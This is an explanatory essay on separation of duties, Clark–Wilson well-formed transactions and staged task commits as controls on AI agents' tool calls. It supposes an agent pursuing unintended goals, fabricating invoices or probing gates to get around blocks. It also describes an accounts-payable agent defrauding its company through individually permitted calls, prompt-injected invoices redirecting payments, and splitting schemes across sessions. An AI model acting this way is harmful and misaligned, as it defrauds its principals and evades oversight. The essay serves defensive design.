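# Separation of Duties and Well-Formed Transactions for Multi-Step AI Agent Actions

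## How individually allowed actions add up to harm

Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may carry out all the steps of a sensitive task. For example, the clerk who enters a new supplier does not also approve that supplier's invoices. A well-formed transaction is a fixed procedure that keeps protected data valid and is the only permitted way to change it. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every sum goes into two accounts, so a one-sided entry makes the totals disagree. Businesses adopted these controls, and began reconciling their books afterwards, because staff make mistakes and some steal. Researchers and software companies are now building the same controls into AI agents, which have begun to do some of the staff's work.

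A *harmful composition* is a set or sequence of actions that does harm even though the rules allow each action on its own. Ordinary permissions leave a party able to do harm this way, and these controls are meant to close that gap.

### Agents, tool calls and permissions

An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with real effects on files, accounts or messages. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reads its context (the text in front of it) and proposes an action, conventional software executes the action, and the result joins the context before the model proposes the next step. The order of steps depends on what the model reads along the way, including text written by strangers, so it is not fixed beforehand.

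A *tool call* is one request by an agent to run a named function with given arguments, such as "pay $4,900 to supplier 4471". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something, for instance by sending an email or running a command. The *history* is the ordered record of tool calls, results, messages and approvals so far.

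A *principal* is a person, agent or service to which a system attributes permissions and actions. A *permission* is a standing rule that lets a principal perform a kind of action, perhaps within a limit. Holding a credential is different from having permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that party may have what it requests.

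A *gate* is a program outside the model that checks each proposed action before it takes effect and either allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a person for a decision. Most gates apply *per-call checks*, which judge each tool call without regard to earlier ones. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls these checks the dominant safeguard for agents. A *sequence-level policy* instead judges each action in light of the history before it.

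There are decent reasons for judging one call at a time. Security engineers have long taught "complete mediation", which means checking every access when it happens instead of once at login. Surapani and colleagues analyze single tool calls for this reason, and checking each call improves on giving an agent a broad credential. Per-call checks also need few resources, since they keep no record of earlier calls. Standard access control already works this way. Muruaga points out that role-based access control, which grants permissions by job role, evaluates each request in isolation against a policy that stays fixed for the session. But an access token that grants "read documents" and "send email" has no field to forbid its holder from reading a confidential document and then emailing it to an outsider. Surapani and colleagues, despite their focus on single calls, list limits on aggregates among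 the main open gaps.

### The fictitious supplier

Suppose a company allows an accounts-payable agent to register suppliers, record deliveries, approve invoices, and pay up to $5,000 at a time. The agent registers a supplier that does not exist. Then, twelve times, it records a delivery that never came, approves an invoice for it, and pays $4,900. These 37 tool calls cost the company $58,800.

Each of the 37 actions passes its own check. The registration form is complete, and the agent may register suppliers. The supplier is on the register, so a delivery from it is allowed. The invoice matches a recorded delivery. The payment settles an approved invoice, and its amount, $4,900, is below the $5,000 threshold.

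Some of these checks consult the company's records, which a per-call check may do. In the formal model of Pandey and colleagues, the local check uses the current state of the system as well as the proposed action. Consulting the records does not help here because the agent wrote them. The evidence of the scheme is in the history, which shows who created each record and how many payments came before.

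*New Jersey Woman Sentenced to Federal Prison for Defrauding an Evansville Business* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Indiana) describes a real case of this scheme. A site manager ordered products, approved invoices and dealt with vendors on behalf of a food service provider. She invented a vendor called Global Solutions, billed for goods that never arrived, and entered fake inventory to hide the missing goods. Thirteen invoices brought in $87,356.31, an average of about $6,700 each.

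The agent in the example has more power than some companies grant. *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* (PYMNTS, August 2026) describes an agent from Coupa, which sells purchasing software. In its first five weeks in production, the agent prepared 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, but a person or a separate system had to approve the release of the money. This requirement is a configuration choice, and another company may omit it. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (PYMNTS, 2026) warns that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments recombines duties that finance departments spent decades separating.

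### Five kinds of harmful composition

The simplest kind is *conflicting roles*, where one party holds two powers that should check each other. WSB-TV reported on an operations manager at an Amazon warehouse who could approve both new vendors and payments. According to federal prosecutors, she had unwitting subordinates enter fake vendors, then approved the vendors and their invoices, and Amazon paid out millions.

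Harm can also come from steps taken in the wrong order. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents stay within what a user authorized, includes an agent that handles the week's vendor bills. The agent is allowed to pull purchase orders and receiving records, run an anomaly check and draft a batch of payments right away, but it must wait for the user to approve the batch before issuing the payments. The payment call can be identical before and after approval, so inspecting the call alone won't show whether it is allowed.

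In a *private-to-outside data flow*, information moves from a private source to a recipient who should not have it. This can happen without any obviously suspicious step. In Muruaga's example, an agent reads a confidential document and then sends an external message, and its permissions allow both actions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that loads a program's credentials while debugging and later includes them in an outgoing email. The user wanted both the debugging and the report, but the email should not have included the credentials.

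*Accumulation* occurs when small amounts that each stay under a limit add up to harm. In one attack scenario from *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how people approve agents' actions, an agent makes ten $50 payments to a known payee in pursuit of a $500 goal. Disclosures can accumulate too. In 22 of 60 runs of a test by Pandey and colleagues, a calendar agent's individually permitted disclosures together gave away more than its user had consented to. The obvious remedy is a limit on the total. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent with caps of $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month. If the fictitious supplier's twelve payments all fell in one month, the monthly cap would block the sixth, after a loss of $24,500. It would also block the sixth of twelve such payments to a real supplier. That would be a *false denial*, a legitimate action that a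 control blocks, and tightening a limit risks more of them.

The remaining kind is *splitting*, where a task runs across several sessions or identities so that no single history contains all of it. An agent might register the supplier on Monday and pay it on Tuesday in a new session with an empty record. Or one party might control two agents with different names and have each do half. *Approve What, Exactly?* includes a scenario in which an agent presents an approval from one session in another. The Indiana case also involved splitting. Over seven years, the site manager sent 119 false invoices through two sham companies and took $489,489.54 from five businesses, each of which could have found only its own share in its own books. Splitting is hard enough to address that some designs exclude it. For example, Muruaga's threat model assumes an adversary who cannot operate across session boundaries.

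Real cases mix these kinds. The fictitious supplier case combines conflicting roles with accumulation, and fixing one leaves the other in place. Under a monthly cap, the agent can still invent a supplier and steal from the company, though more slowly. If a second party registers suppliers, the agent can no longer invent one, but it can still record false deliveries from a real supplier and overpay that supplier $4,900 at a time.

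### Three causes of the same sequence

An honest mistake could produce the 37 calls. Someone mails the company a solicitation designed to look like an invoice, and the agent assumes the sender is a supplier that nobody has entered yet. It registers the firm, fills in the missing delivery record because the document lists goods as delivered, and pays. The same letter arrives every week for twelve weeks.

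Or an outsider may have misled the agent with planted text. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *A2AS* (2025) gives an accounts payable example in which a hidden instruction in a legitimate-looking invoice causes the assistant to replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. Kim and colleagues add that a false value in a financial field can be enough, even without an instruction, if the agent uses it in good faith.

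The agent may also be pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, because training shapes a model's aims only indirectly. Such an agent might divert money to rent computers outside the company's control. In a more ordinary case, an agent whose training rewarded the number of invoices processed might make up invoices to process.

A gate receives the same calls in all three cases, so a rule that forbids one party both to register a supplier and to pay it blocks all three. The drawback is that the calls don't reveal the cause. In a scheduling workflow described by Pandey and colleagues, no per-action guard could distinguish whether the agent's choice of a meeting slot was a harmless tie-break, an adversarial choice or the result of an injected instruction. This is a serious handicap when investigating why an agent acted, but it matters much less when the aim is only to prevent the action.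 Muruaga's evaluation therefore doesn't depend on an attack deceiving the model. The test inserts the attacker's tool call into the run after the first legitimate one and records whether the gate stops it. Accounting controls work the same way, since a company that requires a second signature does not first establish whether the clerk is careless, deceived or dishonest.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) goes further and treats the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as a problem of authorization rather than alignment (giving a model the aims its developers intend). That seems too strong. A rule covers only the sequences its writer thought to forbid, and the agent's aims still determine what happens in all other cases. Muruaga also treats these failures as authorization problems but concedes a similar limit. The proposed system restricts what authority an agent can exercise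 and in what combinations, but it does not determine whether a single authorized action was the right one.

The cause of a harmful sequence matters again once a gate has blocked it. An agent that made a mistake may just report the refusal, but one that serves an attacker or a goal of its own has a reason to look for another route. Muruaga assumes an adversary that can observe which actions succeed and use that to find the boundary between allowed and blocked actions. So rules need to work against an agent that is trying to get around them, even if most of the sequences they stop are mistakes.

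### Integrity and secrecy

Protecting secrecy means controlling who learns what, while protecting integrity means making sure that data change only in authorized and valid ways, so that the records still match the world. The fictitious supplier violates only integrity. No confidential information leaves the company, but its register lists a firm that does not exist and its stock records show goods that never arrived. Sending the confidential document in an outgoing email violates secrecy but leaves every record correct.

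(Usage varies. Qu and colleagues put the leaked credentials under "data flow integrity", because the agent's execution departed from what its user intended. In the older sense of the words, that leak is a breach of secrecy.)

The distinction between secrecy and integrity determines which controls help. Secrecy controls label sensitive information and track where it goes. Those labels would not have protected the $58,800, because the agent was allowed to send payment details to the bank. Protecting integrity requires restricting how records may change and who may change them. Much of the work on agents still leans towards secrecy. The policy that Pandey and colleagues study draws on the access-control and privacy literature, and its main example is an assistant that might reveal why somebody's calendar is full.

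Businesses put preventing fraud and error first, and the loss figures help explain why. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against the organizations they worked for. Billing schemes, which include invoices from shell companies, made up 21% of the cases, with a modest median loss of $90,000 and a median of 14 months before anyone noticed. Investigators chose which cases to submit, so the survey is a poor guide to how common such fraud is, but it does offer evidence of how fraud happens. More than half of the frauds occurred because internal controls were missing or because somebody overrode them.

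The same controls also catch honest mistakes, since comparing an invoice with an independent delivery record exposes a mistyped quantity as readily as a theft. Computer security researchers were slow to take up these controls because their field had developed around protecting military secrets. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson turned the accountants' practice into a formal model.

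## The Clark–Wilson model of well-formed transactions

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, wrote *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* in response to the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computer systems. The Orange Book's main rules came from the handling of classified documents. Every file has a level such as Secret, every user has a clearance, and the system keeps information from reaching users whose clearance is too low. Clark and Wilson thought this was the wrong protection for a company's financial records. Under the military rules, a user who may write to a file may write anything in it. A payroll clerk has to write to the payroll file, and the employer worries about the numbers the clerk enters.

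Clark and Wilson proposed instead to control which programs a person may run on which data, so that the data can change only in ways those programs allow. The paper drew enough interest that 38 researchers, system designers and security managers met that October to critique it. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reprints the paper, the workshop's objections and a reply from Clark and Wilson.

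### Ink ledgers and double entry

Clark and Wilson introduce the well-formed transaction with a bookkeeping practice that long predates computers. Employers told bookkeepers to write in ink and to fix a mistake with a correcting entry, never by erasing. The ledger was therefore also a log, and an erasure was a sign of fraud.

Clark and Wilson's most developed example is double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. When a company pays a supplier $4,800 it owes, the bookkeeper debits accounts payable (the company owes $4,800 less) and credits cash (it has $4,800 less). If a cashier pockets $4,800 and records only the missing cash, the books don't balance, so hiding the theft takes a second false entry. Anderson, Stajano and Lee point out in *Security Policies* that in all but the smallest firms, different clerks keep different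 books, so most frauds need at least two people.

But balanced books can still be wrong. Data are *internally consistent* when the records agree with one another, and *externally consistent* when they agree with the world, as when the stock file lists forty cartons and forty cartons are on the shelf. A program can test internal consistency from the records alone, but not external consistency.

Clark and Wilson's other mechanism, separation of duties, supports external consistency indirectly. In their purchasing example, one person authorizes the order, a second records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorizes payment. If these people act independently, the records should match the world. Clark and Wilson warn that one person who controlled every step could run a fictitious-supplier scheme. The books would still balance, and the fraud would come to light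 only when somebody compared recorded stock with real stock.

### The nine rules

The model has four kinds of component. *Constrained data items* (CDIs) are the data whose integrity matters, such as the ledger and the supplier register. *Unconstrained data items* (UDIs) are all other data, including whatever a user types. *Transformation procedures* (TPs) are programs that carry out well-formed transactions, taking the constrained data from one valid state to another. *Integrity verification procedures* (IVPs) test whether the constrained data are currently valid, as balancing the books does. The company has to define what "valid" means for its own data.

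Five of the rules are for a person to certify, by code review, testing, proof or whatever else the company accepts. The person must certify that:

- C1: the verification procedures really do establish that all constrained data are valid when they run.
- C2: every transformation procedure, given valid data, leaves valid data. The certifier lists which data each procedure may handle.
- C3: the list of who may run what (see E2) separates duties adequately.
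- C4: every transformation procedure writes enough to an append-only log for somebody to reconstruct the operation later.
- C5: every transformation procedure that takes unconstrained input either turns it into valid constrained data or rejects it, whatever the input is.

The other four are for the machine to enforce. The system must:

- E1: let only certified procedures change constrained data, and only the data listed for them under C2.
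- E2: keep a list of triples, each naming a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it, and refuse everything else.
- E3: authenticate every user who tries to run a procedure.
- E4: let only people entitled to certify change these lists, and stop them from running the procedures they certify.

The triple in E2 is the clearest difference between the model and the Orange Book, which uses pairs of a subject and an object. Suppose Ana corrects suppliers' addresses. With pairs, she needs permission to write to the supplier register, which also lets her change a supplier's bank account. With a triple, she may run the correct-address procedure on the register, and that procedure cannot change the bank account.

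The enforcement rules are the same for every application, so one mechanism can serve them all. Certification depends on what each program is for, and someone has to repeat it whenever the program changes. Clark and Wilson therefore tried to have the enforcement rules cover as much as possible.

### Why the data stay valid

The argument for the model is an induction. Write V(s) for "the constrained data are valid in state s".

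1. Somebody runs the verification procedures on the starting state s₀ and they pass. By C1, V(s₀) holds.
2. A user runs a transformation procedure T₁, which produces the state s₁ = T₁(s₀). By C2, T₁ takes valid data to valid data, so V(s₁) holds.
3. The same reasoning applies to T₂, T₃ and so on. Since E1 rules out any other kind of change, V(sₙ) holds after n procedures, for any n.

This reasoning means nobody has to inspect the whole ledger after every payment, but it holds only if nothing except the procedures changes the data. If an administrator edits one row by hand, no later state can be assumed valid. Workshop participants worried about "superzapping", the use of a maintenance utility to write to storage underneath the application, and concluded that the model needs a trustworthy operating system below it. Procedures must also run one at a time, or produce the same result as if they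 had. Otherwise, two payment procedures running at once could each read an invoice as unpaid and pay it. Clark and Wilson leave this requirement to the database software.

The induction covers external consistency only if the verification checks the data against the world outside the computer. Wilson's working group gave the example of an inventory system, where a full verification includes both balancing the records and counting what is in the bins. In their reply, Clark and Wilson describe verification as a practical cross-check. Companies balance their books periodically even when they have had good controls all year, because they don't entirely trust the controls.

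### Biba's integrity levels

Ten years earlier, Kenneth Biba had proposed a simpler way to protect integrity, which Anderson and colleagues describe as the military secrecy model turned upside down. Data and processes have integrity levels. A process may not read data below its level or write data above it, so low-integrity data cannot contaminate high-integrity data. In the *low-water-mark* version, a process may read low-integrity data, but it then drops to that level. LOMAC, a Linux extension, works this way. A program that receives network traffic drops to low integrity, so an attacker who takes it over cannot use it to rewrite the password file.

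Biba's rules carry over easily to agents. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) interprets them to mean that a model may no longer authorize a high-integrity action once it has read untrusted data. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the low-water mark to an agent's memory, so that a memory derived from several inputs has the authority of the least trusted one.

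In accounts payable, every invoice comes from outside, so an agent that reads one drops to the bottom level and can no longer post anything to the ledger. Some trusted program has to lift the invoice's contents to a higher level. Biba's levels don't specify what that program should check, but Rule C5 does. The workshop's summary identifies a two-level Biba scheme inside Clark–Wilson, with constrained data above unconstrained data and the transformation procedures as the trusted means of moving data up. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) guards the same step differently, raising the trust of a stored item only when at least two independent principals corroborate it.

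### Objections and replies

The most serious objection came from the workshop's group on assurance (showing that a system behaves as intended). The group found "valid" and "well-formed" extremely vague, and doubted that any non-trivial definition would make a sequence of well-formed transactions well-formed as a whole. If "valid" means only that the books balance, users can corrupt the accounts in any way that keeps them balanced.

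The induction holds if every procedure preserves the validity of all the constrained data together. In practice, a certifier looks at one procedure and the few items it touches. Suppose a department may approve at most $50,000 of invoices. A procedure that approves a single invoice can leave that invoice valid while pushing the total over the limit. To certify the procedure properly, someone has to notice that the total matters and make the procedure check it.

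A deeper problem is that validity is a property of a state, so a sequence of transactions can be harmful even if every state it passes through is valid. Each of the 37 calls in the fictitious-supplier scheme leaves the records complete, matched and balanced. Because the log is itself constrained data, a company could in principle define "valid" to cover who did what, but the 1987 model gives almost no guidance on writing such definitions. The model also doesn't adequately explain what a half-finished sequence of transactions means, a question raised at the workshop.

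Decisions about separation also interact, as the 1987 paper acknowledges. Letting Ana record deliveries may be harmless until, months later, someone else lets her authorize payments. Whoever certifies C3 must therefore review the whole list whenever any entry changes. One working group warned that this job would rapidly become overwhelming with hundreds of data objects and frequent changes, and suggested listing the conflicts explicitly and having the system enforce them.

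Another complaint was that programmers would probably write a verification procedure from the same specification as the procedure it checks, so both would miss anything the specification left out. Clark and Wilson answered that verification should also compare the data with external reality. That works well for a stockroom but doesn't help when there is nothing outside the system to count.

Clark and Wilson accepted that "framework" might describe their proposal better than "model", and they called separation of duties probably its least understood part. They wrote that a machine would need a list of every sequence of procedures to which separation applies in order to enforce it, and that a person would probably have to supply that list. They said automating such human judgments was probably the most important further work.

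### The rules applied to an agent

*enclawed* (2026), a security design for personal AI assistants, calls the Clark–Wilson model "overengineered for chat-mediated AI" because the model assumes that the application defines its own verification procedures. It borrows only the model's transaction discipline, which it uses for undoing actions. This view is reasonable for an assistant that mostly talks, but an accounts-payable agent works in a department that already balances its books and counts its stock, so much of the work of setting up verification procedures has been done.

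In the mapping, the agent replaces the clerk as the user in the triple. Everything the agent's model writes is unconstrained data, including the tool name and every argument in a tool call (C5). Much of what its tools return is also unconstrained. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorizing agents' actions, warns that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text written by an attacker.

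Tools are the transformation procedures, and E1 requires that the agent have no other route to the protected data. The simplest way to do this is to give the database password to the tool and never show it to the agent. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version from Amazon. The harness (the software that runs a model's tool calls) gives each agent unforgeable tokens for particular directories, code branches and network hosts, and a tool cannot act without the right token. The agent, the tool and the token's scope match the Clark–Wilson triple (E2) fairly exactly.

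Certifying the tools (C2) takes as much work as it did in 1987. *Agenra*'s guarantees hold only if tools have no effects beyond those they declare. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, point out that any gate relying on such declarations shifts trust to the declarations, so an attacker who corrupts them gets past it. A new problem is that an outside company often runs the tool. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, note that a tool's behavior can change while its interface stays the same, and call for rechecking a tool whenever its version changes.

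Authentication (E3) has to identify the individual agent, so agents cannot share a service account. Clark and Wilson admitted that a computer cannot easily tell whether two registered users are the same person, and a second agent is much easier to create than a second human identity. A person still has to review which tools each agent has (C3) and make sure the periodic checks on the data are sound (C1).

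The agent must not be able to write the log of its own actions (C4). In L3M, only the harness writes to the append-only log, and it records each action before the action starts. A crash after an action has an outside effect but before its result is recorded can still leave an entry that somebody has to reconcile.

Rule E4 bars an agent from certifying what it executes. In *Agenra*, the agent may ask for actions but may not change the policy or issue approvals. In L3M, no agent can grant itself permissions, and only a person can approve a build script. But L3M also lets an agent write a new tool and then use it, which conflicts with Clark and Wilson's most basic rule, that whoever creates a procedure may not run it. Eisenach and colleagues respond that the harness checks the program first and that the program can reach only what the agent already could. This limits the damage but doesn't meet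 C2, because the check bounds what the program can touch without showing that it leaves the data valid. If the only way to the ledger is through tools that people have certified, an agent-written program can do no more than call those tools in some order, and the danger again lies in how it combines them.

### A procedure for paying an invoice

Suppose a company orders 40 cartons of gloves at $120 each and lets an agent pay for them. Accountants' usual precondition for such a payment is *three-way matching*, which means that the order, the delivery record and the invoice must agree. Another tool has already turned the supplier's PDF into an invoice record, after checking that its fields make sense (C5). The pay-invoice tool takes a single argument from the model, the number of the invoice, and then works through fixed steps:

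1. It confirms which agent is calling and that this agent may run this tool on these accounts.
2. It looks up the invoice, and refuses if there is no such invoice or if the company has already paid it.
3. It looks up the order and the delivery record. It refuses unless the supplier, item and unit price agree, the quantities don't exceed the order, and the invoice bills for no more cartons than have arrived and not yet been billed.
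4. It takes the supplier's bank account from the supplier register, never from the invoice.
5. In one indivisible step, it marks the invoice as paid and the cartons as billed, debits accounts payable and credits cash by $4,800, writes the log entry, and queues the bank transfer. If any part fails, none of it takes effect.

When the model supplies fewer arguments, there is less to certify under C5. The bank account comes from the register, so a hidden instruction in the invoice to pay a different account cannot redirect the payment unless the agent can also edit the register.

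The words "not yet been billed" in step 3 are easy to leave out. Without them, somebody could enter two invoices for 40 cartons each. Both would match the same order and delivery, and the company would pay $9,600 for $4,800 worth of gloves. Each payment would be valid when considered alone, which makes this a small example of the assurance group's concern.

Exact matching also produces false denials. If the supplier adds $30 for freight that the order didn't mention, a strict tool refuses a valid invoice. A company might therefore tolerate small differences, but a 2% tolerance lets $96 of padding through on this invoice and allows padding on later invoices too.

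Similar conditions now appear in tests of agents. In the benchmark *WeClawArena* (2026), agents for different parties negotiate purchases, and the final purchase, seller and approval records must carry the same transaction, item, quantity, unit price and approval number.

Even the most carefully written tool only compares records with other records. A match is evidence about what is in the storeroom only if independent parties wrote the documents, so C2 does little against fraud without C3.

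### Shells and browsers

Wei and Xiong argue that agents break an assumption behind sixty years of access control, that trusted code fixes the set of requests. Clark–Wilson relies on this assumption less than most models do, because a clerk at a terminal also chose what to request and in what order, and might have been dishonest. Clark–Wilson limits the risk by narrowing what the procedures can do. This works as well for a language model as for a clerk, as long as the procedures really are narrow.

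A general shell runs whatever command the agent types, so it is about as broad as a tool can be. Nobody can certify it under rule C5, which requires a valid result or a refusal for every possible input, because its input is itself a program. If the shell can reach the ledger, E1 fails too, and the induction fails with it. L3M's sandboxed shell has no network access, and every call to it goes through review by default because the harness cannot undo a command or bound its effects in advance. Eisenach and colleagues exclude the unsandboxed shell from their confinement argument.

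A browser fails differently because its operations are clicks and keystrokes, and the website determines what each click does. As Wei and Xiong observe, one click can transfer funds. The bank may well have a certified procedure behind the button, but that procedure protects the bank's own books, which balance whether the money goes to the right supplier or to a thief.

The obvious remedy is to keep shells and browsers away from constrained data and to treat their output as unconstrained input to a narrower tool. An agent can then run any script in a sandbox to analyze invoices, as long as it pays them only through the pay-invoice tool. *Cordon* (2026) has a related rule that untrusted inputs cannot justify a sensitive change until the whole transaction has passed validation. However, somebody must write and certify a tool for each kind of change the agent may make, which gives up some of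 the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

Clark and Wilson conceded that their approach suits data with an external counterpart, and that it is hard to talk about the integrity of a weather forecast before the weather arrives. Much of what people ask agents to write, such as a market analysis or a hiring recommendation, likewise has nothing to certify it against.

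## Running an agent's task as a single transaction

A well-formed transaction protects one change to the records. The pay-invoice tool pays an invoice completely or not at all, but it checks nothing about the task around it, so it would not detect a scheme like the fictitious supplier. An obvious remedy is to treat the whole task as one transaction. The agent works through the task provisionally, and the changes take effect only after a program outside the model has examined everything the task would do. *Staging* means holding back an action's outside effect until that program has validated the whole task.

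### Database transactions and compensating actions

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions. A program opens a transaction, makes any number of changes, and then either commits them all or rolls them all back. The database saves each old value before overwriting it, so a rollback can restore it. Transactions provide four guarantees, known as ACID: atomicity (all the changes take effect or none do), consistency (the result satisfies the database's rules), isolation (transactions that run at the same time don't interfere with one another) and durability (committed changes survive a crash).

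*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) restates these guarantees for agents. Its version of atomicity covers model calls, tool calls, document edits and external actions, but guarantees only that a failed task's "recoverable effects" will be undone. A database can guarantee more because it holds all the data it changes. An agent's task also affects a bank, a mail server and other people's calendars, which the agent's software cannot simply restore to their earlier state.

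Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* in 1987 for long-running work of this kind. A saga pairs each step T₁, T₂, T₃ with a compensating action C₁, C₂, C₃ that reverses its effect, as a refund reverses a charge. If the fourth step fails, the system runs C₃, C₂ and C₁ in that order. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the idea to agents and stores each step's inputs, outputs and context so that the system can later determine what to reverse. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with snapshots of the agent's own files and running programs. Before the agent changes a row in a remote database, a proxy saves the old row, and it blocks any request it has no way to reverse. In tests on system and database administration, Planarian added 1% to 3% to completion times.

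Such tools are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

Compensation also cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 runs of a workflow in which the agent prepared an email and the task then had to abort, for instance because a tool failed or timed out. With a saga, 400 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. With the agent restored from a checkpoint and its steps replayed, 200 went out. Holding each email until commit stopped all of them, and in a control test it delivered all 500 emails that should have gone. This protection depends on someone classifying email as irreversible. When the researchers deliberately misclassified it, 300 unwanted emails went out.

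Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can duplicate its actions. The restored agent writes its request again, possibly with a new reference number, so a bank that uses those numbers to recognize duplicates may treat it as a new payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, got a duplicate transaction in all ten of their restore trials and in none of ten trials without a restore. Restoring a checkpoint also may not help if the agent's plan was wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated.

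All this favors checking before release over repairing afterwards.

### How Cordon stages a task

*Cordon*, a June 2026 paper by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, describes a prototype that sits where the harness dispatches tool calls. The prototype sorts what the agent produces into three kinds.

*Result objects* are the values that tools return or that later steps derive from them, such as a file's contents or a summary. Cordon gives each one a handle and records a link whenever a later step uses it. These links make up the *lineage*, Cordon's form of provenance. Changes to local files go into *shadow state*, a provisional layer over the real files, where only the agent sees them. Messages, payments and other outside effects wait in an *outbox*.

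The running example is an agent that a company asks to diagnose an outage:

1. The agent reads an application log, which happens to contain an API key (a password that one program uses with another). Cordon registers the log as a result object that contains a secret.
2. The agent runs commands that summarize the failures. The summary becomes a second object, with a link back to the log.
3. The agent writes a note on how to fix the problem. The note goes into shadow state.
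4. The agent prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. The message goes into the outbox, along with its destination, its lineage and a number that prevents Cordon from sending it twice.

Each step here is reasonable, since the agent's job includes reading logs and telling the team. But the path from log to summary to Slack message would carry a secret to an outside service. When the task ends, Cordon's validator follows that path and checks whether the channel has authority to receive data from the log. If it doesn't, Cordon cancels the message and discards the shadow state. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key would catch a message that quoted it, but could miss one that contained it in encoded form.

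### The commit condition

The protocol has three phases. In the *prepare* phase, the agent works and Cordon collects changes and effects. In the *validate* phase, Cordon judges them together. It then *commits* or *aborts*. The condition for committing a transaction T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

E stands for the outside effects, W for the local writes and D for the local deletions. Cₜ stands for the constraints at the moment of the decision: what the user wants, what authority the agent has, and which policy applies. Cordon may commit only if the transaction is valid under those constraints, every outside effect is still in the outbox, and Cordon can still undo every local change. Because Cordon uses the constraints at the moment of the decision, a user who withdraws permission halfway through a task can still stop whatever is in the outbox.

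In the Clark–Wilson model, "valid" describes the data, whereas in Cordon it describes how the changes came about, so two tasks that would leave identical ledgers can get different verdicts. Cordon defines validity with nine rules. One forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorized destination, and another ties each human approval to one object, one action, one destination and one period of time.

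None of the nine would stop the fictitious supplier. If the agent ran the whole scheme as one task, the outbox would hold twelve payments with links back to a supplier record that the same agent had created. A company would need that evidence to stop the scheme, but it would have to write its own rule to use it. Even that rule would fail if the agent split the scheme across two tasks, because each task opens a new transaction.

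Cordon commits in two steps because it controls the files but not the outside world. It first writes a manifest listing what it is about to do. It then moves the local changes into place together and releases the outside effects, recording the status of each. If the system crashes in between, Cordon resends an effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the effect for audit or compensation.

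### Histories that look the same

*Cordon* also gives a general argument for looking at whole tasks. For a history H, let π(H) be the part that a given control receives as input. Suppose H is harmful, H′ is harmless, and π(H) = π(H′). The control then cannot distinguish the two histories, and making it stricter or laxer only changes which one it gets wrong.

Suppliers paid through the call "pay $4,900 to supplier 4471" can have different histories. The agent may have registered supplier 4471 itself an hour ago, or a purchasing clerk may have registered it in 2019. A check that has access only to the call must allow both payments or refuse both. A check that also looks up who created the supplier's record can distinguish the two cases, even though it still evaluates one call at a time. The argument therefore counts against per-call checks only to the extent that they lack such information.

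It is hard to dispute but modest, since it doesn't show how often harmful and harmless histories coincide in practice. It also applies to Cordon, because Cordon records which results fed into which actions but not what happened inside the model.

Seeing the history doesn't guarantee a good decision either. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed 16 language models 1,139 simulated tasks heading for harm, one turn at a time. Each model was supposed to interrupt after the first sign of danger and before the damage became irreversible. On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.6% of tasks. The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted inside the window and named the right hazard in 40.7%. All of these models are now well behind the frontier, so current ones may do better. Staging would also make the job easier, because a judge who can wait until the end of the task doesn't have to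 guess from early signs.

### The forty-five test cases

The main test in *Cordon* uses 45 multi-step tasks from areas such as coding, office work and customer support. Each leads to an effect that policy forbids: a write to a sensitive file, such a write hidden inside a command, a secret sent out directly, a secret transformed and then sent out by a command, or a mass deletion. An agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no defense committed the forbidden effect in all 45 tasks. Adapted versions of existing defenses stopped 14 before commit, detected 5 only after commit, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

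In one case, the agent reads a setup note and runs a helper command that looks routine but appends a line to the SSH configuration, which governs remote logins. A defense that inspects the request finds only a helper command, but Cordon runs the command against shadow state, so its validator can check which file changed. In another case, a cleanup command deletes many files in a folder where the agent is allowed to work, and Cordon finds more staged deletions than policy permits. Because a single command does the damage in both cases, they are good evidence for testing a command before committing its effects, but weaker evidence for the importance of judging a sequence of commands together.

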